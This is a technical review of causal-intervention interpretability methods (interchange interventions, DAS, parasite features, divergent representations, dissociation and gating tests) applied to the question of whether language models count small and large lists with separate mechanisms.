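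Copying the activation along the same direction from a run with 3 into a run with 5 or 14 makes the network answer 3, and copying it from a run with 14 into a run with 3 makes it answer 14. A single shared variable would produce the same answers, although S and L are separate. S and this direction both score perfectly on short lists, so a search on those lists gives no basis for choosing S.

The illusion occurs here only because the values of P are widely spaced. A swap along the direction halfway between the two passes on half of the difference in P, and a swap at any other angle passes on less. With rotations, an unused record must therefore vary at least twice as much as the effect it is supposed to produce.

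### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises both sides of the dispute that followed. Makelov and colleagues consider such swaps unfaithful because they use a direction that the rest of the network ignores. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that a real variable may lie partly along ignored directions, so a swap that relies on them is not flawed for that reason alone.

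Splitting R_small into parts and finding that one of them has no effect is weak evidence of an illusion. For example, a network might store its count along the direction (0.8, 0.6) while the next layer reads only the first coordinate. The second coordinate then has no effect, but a swap along (0.8, 0.6) still changes the count that the network uses.

The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the original paper. Makelov and colleagues say that subspace patching isn't inherently unfit for interpretability, but they ask for additional evidence that a subspace is faithful.

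The reply seems right that ignored directions are a poor criterion, but that doesn't make the swap through D a good explanation of how the network counts. For that, the part that changes the answer must also differ between lists in ordinary runs. The first coordinate does differ in the (0.8, 0.6) network, but D doesn't in the other network.

A researcher can test this by measuring the directions along which ordinary activations vary and removing any change outside those directions from each swap. In the network with S, L and D, this removes the change to D, and the answer stays at 14. In the (0.8, 0.6) network, it removes nothing, and the swap still works. Real activations vary at least slightly in every direction, so the researcher has to choose a threshold for how much variation counts and should check that the result doesn't depend on it.

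### Parasite features

Restricting swaps to natural variation doesn't help if the direction that changes the output is already active in ordinary runs. A parasite feature combines a direction that distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. The network may use both directions, but for different purposes. Sutter, Yao and colleagues treat the dormant-direction illusion as a special case of this.

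One thought experiment uses a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Someone adds a neuron with the value −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, but gives it no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Yet swapping activations along a direction midway between this neuron and the model's direction for verb number, at 45 degrees to each, can make the subject's gender control whether the model prints "is" or "are".

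Flexible linear maps make such links easier to form. For a swap of one coordinate, they can measure the difference along a direction r and write it along another direction w:

h′ = h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) w

Ordinary DAS with one direction requires r and w to be the same, but an invertible linear map requires only that r · w = 1. Suppose d distinguishes the inputs, s steers the output, and the two are perpendicular. The construction then uses r = d and w = d + λs.

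The factor λ amplifies the difference, so the values in the record don't need to be widely spaced. If a record of list length rose by only 0.1 per item, λ = 10 would turn a difference of two items into a change of 2 in the answer.

*Parasite Features* proves that a suitable factor λ exists when there is a steering direction and the inputs form two tight, well-separated groups. λ has to be large enough for a swap between groups to change the output, but small enough for a swap within a group to leave it unchanged. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions, because a rotation can't amplify. Both theorems concern variables with two values. A parasitic count would also need a steering direction that moves the answer in proportion to the record. This is plausible, but neither theorem proves it.

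### A carry that the model may not use

The main experiment again tests the carry in two-digit addition, which Mueller and colleagues had trouble locating with DAS. Llama-3.1-8B solves more than 99% of these problems. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so replacing the first problem's carry value with the second's should change the answer from 91 to 81.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the activation, applies a linear transformation to the first two coordinates and swaps one of them. They trained the maps on 34,400 pairs and tested them on 1,000 others. These maps controlled the carry much better than rotations did, and worked best at layer 20.

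That result alone could mean that the model has a carry variable that rotations are too rigid to find. To test whether the model needs the two coordinates, both were erased. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while erasing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. This suggests that the model hardly depends on the two coordinates, but it isn't conclusive because networks can sometimes compensate for damage.

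They also trained the same kind of map on deliberately absurd rules, in which the carry changes the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. No sensible method of addition would use a carry to add 7, for example. Yet for each of the nine numbers, the swaps produced the predicted answer at least 96.6% of the time. This is the most damaging result for the carry hypothesis, because the search succeeds about as easily for a hypothesis that is plainly false.

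Moving activations around the plane of the two coordinates shows how a swap can succeed without a shared variable. Activations from problems with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but all of them lay in a region where the printed sum didn't change. The sum rose or fell by 10 only when the activation moved along the other diagonal. With a real variable, we would expect each group's activations to lie in the region that produces that group's output. Ordinary subject–verb agreement in the language model Pythia-1b showed this pattern.

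Rotations may also find parasites. The researchers trained maps on the rule from their thought experiment, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They scored each swap by how much it raised the log odds of the intended verb form. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer scored 2.03 with rotations and 2.83 with the more flexible maps. In GPT-2 medium, rotations scored 2.53 and the flexible maps 2.46, so rotations did just as well at finding a rule that there is no reason to expect the model to follow.

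Sutter, Yao and colleagues don't advise giving up flexible maps, since networks may store some variables in ways that rotations can't isolate. They advise treating high intervention accuracy as necessary but not sufficient, and checking whether each apparent pathway is parasitic. They also point out that finding a parasitic pathway doesn't prove the variable is absent. Llama, for example, could still hold a carry in a non-linear form.

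In a test across number ranges, the absurd rule could be that the kind of item changes the count. Swapping activations from a list of tools into a list of fruit would have to raise the answer by 2, and the reverse swap lower it by 2. If the search learns this rule as easily as the real one, its success with counts means little. If the absurd rule also transfers from short lists to long ones, the ranges share a direction that changes the network's numerical answer, which is a weaker finding than a shared count.

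In counting tasks, the most obvious alternative explanation for a successful transfer is that the swapped activations carry a record of list length. The mixed lists described earlier guard against this because the source and base have the same total length, so swapping that record changes nothing.

### Maps that can fit anything

With unrestricted non-linear maps, a high score may not depend on any particular directions in the network. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that such maps can align any network with any algorithm, assuming, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that the network solves the task. A sufficiently complex map can then substitute, for each input, an activation that produces the required answer. The map works like a lookup table, which Sutter and colleagues describe as a form of extreme overfitting.

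New test inputs can expose a lookup table, but only if they don't reuse the parts of the training inputs that the table relies on. In one of the paper's tasks, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The variable to swap is the order in which the names appear. The earlier result of 100% IIA on models with random weights came from new test sentences that reused names from training.

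Sutter and colleagues then trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another. The map no longer worked for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and random weights. For the trained version of the same model, a non-linear map still worked perfectly and a rotation worked reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the network that had learned the task from the one that had not.

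For counts, testing on new numbers is the equivalent of testing on new names, because a memorised lookup table would still work on new prompts that use the same few counts. The reuse test goes further and holds out an entire range, so an overfitted map is unlikely to pass it by memorising examples. Such a map can easily pass when the training includes both ranges, as it does when a subspace is fitted to pooled data or to swaps between the ranges.

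The same overfitting can make a shared variable look like two mechanisms. A map that has memorised what to do with 1 to 4 will fail on 5 to 8 even if the network uses one variable for both ranges. Another experiment in the paper shows how easily a map can memorise. The map had to isolate the identity of the first object in a small network that compares pairs of objects. It scored over 0.99 on its training data when there were 1,000 examples, but at most 0.55 when there were 1.28 million, on a task with only two possible answers. The earlier check, which tests the map on numbers left out within a range, guards against mistaking memorisation for separate mechanisms.

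Even success on new inputs doesn't always identify the algorithm. This problem, called non-identifiability, arises when several algorithms fit the same network. The clearest demonstration uses two ways of computing one logical result from three conditions, p, q and r:

- (p and q) or (q and r)
- q and (p or r)

The two algorithms always give the same answer, so a network's ordinary outputs can't show which one it uses. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second, then tried to fit both algorithms to each network. With rotations, the correct algorithm fitted almost perfectly at the second layer, while the wrong one had an IIA of about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. With non-linear maps, both algorithms fitted both networks almost perfectly on inputs not used to train the maps.

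This experiment is a good reason to use the simplest map that works, at least when there is reason to expect a linear code. But a successful transfer using a rotation doesn't guarantee a shared variable. Non-identifiability and parasitism are also separate problems, because an alignment could join two unrelated directions even if it were the only one that fitted the network.

### Activations that the network never produces

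Even with a faithful choice of directions, a swap can mislead if it creates an activation unlike any that occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that such activations are hard to avoid. A swap combines some coordinates from one activation with the rest from another. If natural activations form a convex region, these combinations all stay inside it only when the region is a box aligned with the swapped directions. Three common kinds of intervention, including boundless DAS in Alpaca, moved activations measurably away from the natural distribution.

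In plain lists, the count and the length always match, so natural activations don't cover every combination of the two. Swapping only the count from a 12-item list into a 14-item list creates a mismatch of two items, while swapping it from a 14-item list into a 3-item list creates a mismatch of eleven. Swaps between ranges are therefore more likely to produce unnatural activations than swaps within a range.

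The paper calls a shift harmless if it doesn't affect the computation in question, for example because the next layer ignores it, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive in ordinary runs. Whether a shift matters depends on the claim the researcher wants to make.

A small invented network shows how a hidden pathway can produce the predicted answer. Lists of up to eight items have the activation (n, 0), and longer lists have (n, n). The network adds up the outputs of three units:

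- Unit A outputs the first coordinate, but never more than 8.
- Unit B outputs the second coordinate minus 8, or 0 if that is negative.
- Unit C outputs the first coordinate minus the second minus 8, or 0 if that is negative.

Only the first coordinate differs between short lists, so R_small is that coordinate.

| Input or swap | Activation | A | B | C | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of 3 | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
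| List of 14 | (14, 14) | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| 14 into 3 | (14, 0) | 8 | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 into 14 | (3, 14) | 3 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| 12 into 14 | (12, 14) | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |

Swapping the activation for 14 into a run where the value is 3 gives the answer that a shared variable predicts, but the last 6 of the 14 comes from unit C instead of unit B, which normally supplies it. Unit C is inactive on every ordinary list. The reverse exchange and the reuse test both fail here, which is another reason to run all the tests.

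In a real network, the researcher can record which units respond after a swap and check whether they ever respond to ordinary inputs with the same count. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* suggests such a check and recommends reporting how far swaps push activations from natural ones. It also recommends repeating swaps in varied contexts, because a shift that has no effect in one prompt may change the answer in another. For counting, the contexts could differ in the items, the wording of the question and the text before the list.

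Mixed lists can keep swapped activations close to natural ones. If the source has three fruits among fourteen items and the base has fourteen fruits, swapping the count produces three fruits in a list of fourteen, a combination that occurs naturally. However, models count mixed lists poorly.

Another option is to train the map to keep swapped activations close to natural ones, as in the proposed rerun with recurrent networks. In Alpaca, a small penalty for distance from natural activations reduced the shift without lowering IIA. But an activation close to natural ones can still trigger a hidden pathway, so the penalty only reduces this risk.

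### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Despite these problems, the best evidence that swaps can reveal how networks normally work comes from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In it, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether variables located by swapping could predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on unfamiliar kinds of input.

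The paper's most successful method takes a new input and copies its value of the causal variable into several inputs that the model has already answered correctly. If the model then gives the answers that the hypothesised algorithm would give, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new input is also correct. The reasoning is that a model that still computes the variable properly is probably still solving the task in the way that worked before.

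They tested this on five tasks, including the price brackets used with Alpaca and the sentences about one person giving something to another. They altered the inputs for each task in two ways, using changes such as typing errors, translated names or a different currency. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

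The method did best in eight of the ten altered settings and improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier approaches. When the prices were changed to another currency, it scored 0.86, while the model's own confidence and a probe on the last token of the prompt each scored 0.63. The variables found by swaps predicted behaviour on altered inputs better than other internal features did, which would be hard to explain if swaps mostly found accidental pathways.

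Huang and colleagues used algorithms that earlier studies had proposed and tested, so the results may not extend to every subspace with a high IIA. Prediction generally improved with higher IIA, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some subspaces in early layers had a high IIA and still predicted poorly on altered inputs, probably because the model computes those variables whether or not its final answer is right.

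Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the subspace that predicts behaviour better when two have a similar IIA. The same comparison could help between number ranges. If R_small predicts which long lists the model will count correctly about as well as R_large does, the model is more likely to use R_small's directions for large counts in ordinary runs.

For counting tasks, the researcher should also examine the model's wrong answers, because a parasite that draws on list length would predict the correct answers well too. Such a parasite always carries the true count, so it differs from the model's answer exactly when the model is wrong. Suppose the model miscounts a list of fourteen items as 12, and the error arises before the layer where the swap is made. A subspace that holds the model's own count should carry 12 into another list, whereas a record of length would carry 14.

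## Confirming separate mechanisms and locating the boundary

A subspace learned on small counts can fail on large ones for many reasons, and ruling them out one by one still shows only that the subspace has no effect there. To show that a network has two mechanisms, a researcher needs results that would be unlikely with a single mechanism. The subspace learned on each range should control the answer in that range but not in the other, and removing it should impair answers only in that range. The network should also have a gate, which is another part of the activation that, when swapped, changes which subspace the network uses.

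### Removing one mechanism at a time

To remove a subspace, the researcher replaces its coordinates with their average over all lists and measures how often the model still counts correctly. Suppose removing R_small cuts accuracy on small counts from 98% to 15% but leaves accuracy on large counts at 88%, while removing R_large cuts accuracy on large counts to 10% but hardly affects small ones. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation.

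Half of the pattern is much weaker evidence. Large counts are usually harder, so almost any damage may affect them more, and a late component that harms only high counts would also give a one-sided result. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a similar asymmetry on a task that seems to involve only one mechanism. Their models had to continue a sequence of tokens that had appeared earlier in the prompt. They divided the tokens into four bands, from rare to common, and searched five models for each band's circuit, a small set of internal connections that can do most of the task alone. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on more common tokens, but circuits from the two more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on rarer tokens. The rare-token circuits were also larger, which probably explains the difference.

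Finding different components for small and large counts is not enough to show two mechanisms. In that model, two circuits from different bands shared on average only 37% of their combined connections, but two circuits from the same band shared only 39%, so most of the difference came from the search itself. Swapping complete activations between bands gave the source's answer at least 94% of the time in every model except the smallest, about as often as swapping within a band.

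To check that their tests could detect two mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task that requires two. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, a small transformer must either copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven of ten networks learned both rules. In six of those, removing the attention heads from layers 1–3 impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLP blocks from the same layers did the reverse.

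To measure how much the connections specific to one rule helped with the other, the researchers then divided the gain in accuracy on the other rule by the gain on the connections' own rule. This ratio averaged −0.056 in the six networks, so the connections did not help on average. For the frequency bands in the copying task, it was between 0.81 and 0.97. The contrast is large enough to distinguish one mechanism from two, at least when the two are as separate as these, but mechanisms for small and large counts might overlap more.

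Complete failure in both directions may be uncommon in ordinary language models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares 136 pairs of task variants and finds only seven in which neither variant's circuit works on the other.

Even a double dissociation isn't conclusive. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites 1993 work in which Plaut and Shallice produced crossed deficits by damaging networks to varying degrees, although the networks had no separate modules. Removal can also put a network into a state that never occurred in training. A swap is less likely to do this because it replaces one count with another. The case for two mechanisms is therefore stronger when the removal and transfer results agree.

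### Finding the gate

In the algorithm with two variables and a gate, S holds small counts, L holds large counts and G determines which one the network prints. The table shows the printed answer after swaps between lists of three and fourteen items, with an empty variable treated as 0.

| Swapped | 3 into 14 | 14 into 3 |
|---|---|---|
| S | 14 | 0 |
| L | 0 | 3 |
| G | 0 | 0 |
| S and G | 3 | 0 |
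| L and G | 0 | 14 |

Swapping S alone from the short list into the long one has no effect, but swapping S and changing the gate makes the output 3. To look for such a gate in a real network, the researcher can freeze R_small and search for a few additional directions that, when swapped together with R_small, make the network output 3.

The search might find directions that hold a second copy of the count instead of a gate. To check, the researcher can set the R_small coordinates to their values from a list of three and the additional coordinates to their values from a list of five. If the additional directions are a gate, the network should still print 3, because three and five are both small. If they hold a count, it may print 5.

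The gate is easier to find if the network computes both variables for every list. For example, if S stops at 8 on long lists, then swapping only the gate's activation from a list of three into a list of fourteen makes the network output 8.

### Effects that depend on other components

The table also shows that L's apparent importance depends on which run the researcher tests it in. Replacing L in the long-list run lowers the answer from 14 to 0, but putting the long list's L into the short-list run changes nothing. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) explains why patching often gives conflicting results like these. A component's measured effect includes its interaction with the rest of the network, which the patch leaves unchanged.

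They write this as

NIE = PIE + INT

For L, the natural indirect effect (NIE) is how far the answer falls when the short list's L replaces the long list's L in the long-list run, which is 14 − 0 = 14. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is how far the answer rises when the long list's L replaces the short list's L in the short-list run, which is 3 − 3 = 0. The interaction (INT) is NIE − PIE, which is 14 − 0 = 14.

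In the long-list run, S therefore looks absent, while the effects of L and G look too large. Replacing either L or G lowers the answer by 14, although the two lists' answers differ by only 11. Adding up the effects of single components would describe this network poorly.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues found large interactions in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming the person who receives something. They measured how much each attention head favoured the right name over the wrong one. One head had a PIE of 2.575, the highest of the 144 heads, but an NIE of only 0.294, because it added much less when the rest of the network also had the normal input. Nine other heads contributed little alone but ranked among the 26 most important by NIE, because they work through other heads.

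A backup can hide the damage in the removal test. In the same network, removing one backup head lowered the score by only 0.05 at first, but by 0.31 after the researchers removed the main group of heads that produce the recipient's name. If removing R_small does little harm to small counts, the researcher should look for a backup before concluding that the model doesn't use R_small.

Interactions tend to be smaller when the two inputs are similar, and they vanish if the inputs differ only in the patched component. For subject–verb agreement, where the inputs differed by one word, NIE and PIE ranked GPT-2's heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. When the prompts for the recipient task differed more, the correlation fell to 0.509.

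In the gated network, lists of twelve and fourteen items differ only in L, so swapping L in either direction changes the answer by 2, and the interaction is zero. This is another reason to start with swaps within a range. But the gate can be detected only with swaps between ranges, where the researcher should patch in both directions and test combinations of components as well as single ones.

### A slope or a step

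All of these tests require a boundary between small and large counts. The researcher can look for one, rather than assume it, by measuring IIA for every ordered pair of different counts. Counts from 1 to 12 give 132 such pairs.

The subspace should be small. The two counts in each training pair should differ by only one or two, but the pairs should cover the whole range. Few such pairs cross any particular boundary, so including a gate in the subspace would barely improve the fit to the training pairs. If the subspace did include a gate, swaps across the boundary would succeed and hide the boundary.

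The table gives invented scores for two networks. The first has a single variable, but each swap moves it only part of the way toward the source value, so IIA falls by about 0.045 for each additional step between source and base. The second has two mechanisms, one for numbers up to 5 and the other for larger numbers.

| Base count | One variable, source 2 | One variable, source 11 | Two mechanisms, source 2 | Two mechanisms, source 11 |
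|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| 2 | – | 0.58 | – | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| 11 | 0.57 | – | 0.14 | – |
| 12 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.91 |

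With source 2 and bases from 3 to 12, a straight line fits the first network's results with a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.064 for the best step between two flat levels. For the second network, a step after 5 fits better than a line, with an error of 0.019 compared with 0.198.

A real boundary should stay in the same place for every source, so the columns for source 11 give a further check. In the network with one variable, the lowest scores move to the shortest lists, because those are now furthest from the source. In the other network, the break stays between 5 and 6.

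To use all the pairs at once, the researcher can fit

IIA(a, b) ≈ c₀ − c₁|a − b| − c₂(a + b)/2 − c₃X

Here a and b are the two counts, and X is 1 if a proposed boundary lies between them and 0 otherwise. The smooth version sets c₃ to zero and allows for a decline with size and distance like the one in the recurrent networks. The step version estimates c₃ separately for each of the 11 possible boundaries.

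The best of 11 boundaries will always fit the original scores at least as well as the smooth version. The researcher should therefore compare both versions on new prompts. Simulating scores from the smooth version also helps, because it shows how often chance alone produces an equally large improvement. A break between 9 and 10 needs extra care because the answer gains a digit there.

A network can shift gradually from one mechanism to another, so a smooth curve doesn't prove that it uses only one. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found such a shift when they gave language models lists of up to twenty facts, such as who loves which food, and asked about one of them. A model could find the answer by using the fact's position in the list, matching the word in the question, or following a direct pointer to the answer. The researchers chose sources and bases for which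 the three methods would give different answers.

In Gemma-2-2b, swapping the position controlled the answer for the first and last facts but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle of the list, where word matching and pointers had more influence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues then predicted the model's output probabilities with a weighted sum of the three methods, using weights that changed along the list. The predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the real probabilities, compared with 0.44 for position alone and 0.50 for treating all answers as equally likely. A network could blend two counting mechanisms in the same way, in which case there would be no single boundary between them.

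The mixture was visible because the three methods predicted different answers to the same swap. A researcher who found a gradual curve for counts would need a similar test. For example, if a model used a running count for short lists and the list's length for long ones, the researcher could vary the count and the length separately in lists that mix fruits and tools.

### Grouping inputs by successful swaps

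Fitting a step assumes that the network divides counts at a single point. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger's method of combining causal models avoids this assumption by looking for groups of inputs on which one algorithm describes the network well.

For each candidate algorithm, Pîslar and colleagues draw a graph with one node per input. Their task of adding three numbers gives 1,000 nodes. For every pair of inputs, they swap the candidate's variable in both directions. The link between the two has a weight of 1 if both swaps give the predicted answer, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. The IIA of a group of m inputs is the average weight of its links:

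IIA of group = 2 × (sum of link weights) ÷ (m(m − 1))

The researcher sets a minimum IIA, and the search then goes through these steps:

1. For each candidate, sort the unassigned inputs by the total weight of their links.
2. Add inputs in that order until the next one would take the group's IIA below the minimum.
3. Keep the candidate with the largest group, set that group aside and repeat with the remaining inputs.

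Any remaining inputs go to a trivial algorithm that computes the whole answer in one step. This algorithm always fits but gives no information about how the network works.

Pîslar and colleagues measure a description's faithfulness by its IIA and its strength by the share of inputs outside the trivial algorithm. These two measures trade off against each other. In their example with eight inputs, the better of two candidates has an IIA of 0.29 over all eight. With a minimum IIA of 0.4, the search keeps five inputs, whose IIA is 0.45, and leaves three unexplained. With a lower minimum, the description would cover more inputs but less accurately.

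In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, no algorithm with intermediate steps had fitted all the sums. Applying the method there showed that combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than single algorithms when the minimum IIA was 0.9 or higher. For some inputs, one successful combination used an algorithm in which the third number was still separate. For others, it used one that had already added the second and third numbers. Combining all the candidates gave the highest coverage. At a minimum of 0.8, single algorithms covered as many inputs as combinations did.

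The advantage was clearer in tests at layer 10 on 64 true-or-false expressions. Requiring an IIA of at least 1, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs, while one combination of algorithms covered 75% and another covered 88%.

These results show that a network can be in different states for different inputs at the same layer, but the groups aren't necessarily separate mechanisms. Some sums may be further along than others in the same computation. Large counts may also form in later layers than small ones, so the researcher should repeat the grouping at several layers. If the border between groups moves up gradually, from 5 at one layer to 6 at the next and so on, a difference in timing is more likely than separate mechanisms.

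### One group, two groups or many

To apply the method to counts from 1 to 12, the researcher can treat each count as a node and use the average IIA between two counts as the link between them. The search then repeats on the remaining counts, using the same subspace each time.

For the invented network with two mechanisms, suppose IIA is 0.95 between small counts, 0.90 between large counts and 0.15 across the boundary. With a minimum of 0.75, the search starts with 6 to 12, because these counts have the highest total weights. Adding any smaller count would lower the group's IIA to 0.71, so the group stays at 6 to 12, and the search then finds 1 to 5 as the other group. A minimum of 0.85 gives the same result.

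In the network with one variable, the average IIA over all pairs is 0.785, so a cut-off of 0.75 puts all twelve numbers in one group. But with a cut-off of 0.85, the search can return three groups: 3–9, 10–12 and 1–2. These borders result from applying a cut-off to a smooth decline in IIA. The researcher should therefore try several cut-offs and trust only the borders that stay in place.

If swaps succeed only within many small groups of counts, and the groups change with the subspace, this suggests that the network uses many narrow rules rather than two systems. In the earlier example, some rules responded to intervals of four counts and others to the remainder after dividing by 4. Swapping a subspace that holds only the remainder rules works within each interval, so the groups are 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12. Swapping a subspace that holds only the interval rules works between counts with the same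 remainder, such as 1, 5 and 9.

The original search could miss these groups, because every count would have the same total weight. It might start with two counts from different groups and stop immediately. A safer version would start from each count in turn and always add the count with the strongest links to the group so far.

Any grouping also needs a comparison with chance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares clusters of examples with random splits of the same data. For task variants whose circuits transferred in at least one direction, the clusters were not consistently more structured than the splits. For counts, the researcher can shuffle the IIA values among the pairs and rerun the search, then test any groups found in the real data on new prompts.

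### Narrow rules and conflicting cues

A removal test can make one of many narrow rules look like a mechanism for a whole range. Nikankin and colleagues tested the arithmetic rules they had found by removing all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and usually fell less on other problems. Someone who removed only a rule for results between 150 and 180 might conclude that the model had a separate mechanism for that range.

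The drop was only partial because each problem relies on several rules, and because some rules don't respond to every problem that fits them. Removing neurons from many of the rules that applied to a particular problem reduced accuracy much further. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought it close to zero. If counting worked this way, removing the rules for one interval should cause a moderate loss there, and removing rules for remainders should cause similar losses across the whole range.

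A model can also use the same few cues for every input and still fail mainly in one region. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the larger of two quantities, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. "Number-specific" means cues about the difference between the two written numbers, not rules for particular numbers. In this example, the number cue favours 110 cm and the unit cue favours 1.2 m.

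Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart but dropped sharply when they were close. Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B preferred each answer when comparing metric lengths. The true difference in size explained 69% of the variation in the model's preferences, while two cues alone, which number was larger and which unit was larger, explained 82%. For close comparisons, the true difference explained 2% and the cues explained 76%. The errors therefore seem to come from conflicts between the cues, not from a switch to another mechanism.

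They also used DAS to take the number difference from one source and the unit difference from another. The model gave the predicted answer more often when they swapped these variables than when they swapped the two quantities converted to a common scale. This held at every layer they reported, although each variable had a large subspace of 512 dimensions.

A counting model might similarly combine a running count with a rough estimate from the length of the list. It could then make more errors on long lists because the two cues disagree more often. Swapping in activations for each cue from a different input would test this. If both cues affect the answer for short and long lists, the model doesn't need a gate, and the drop in accuracy doesn't mark a boundary between mechanisms.
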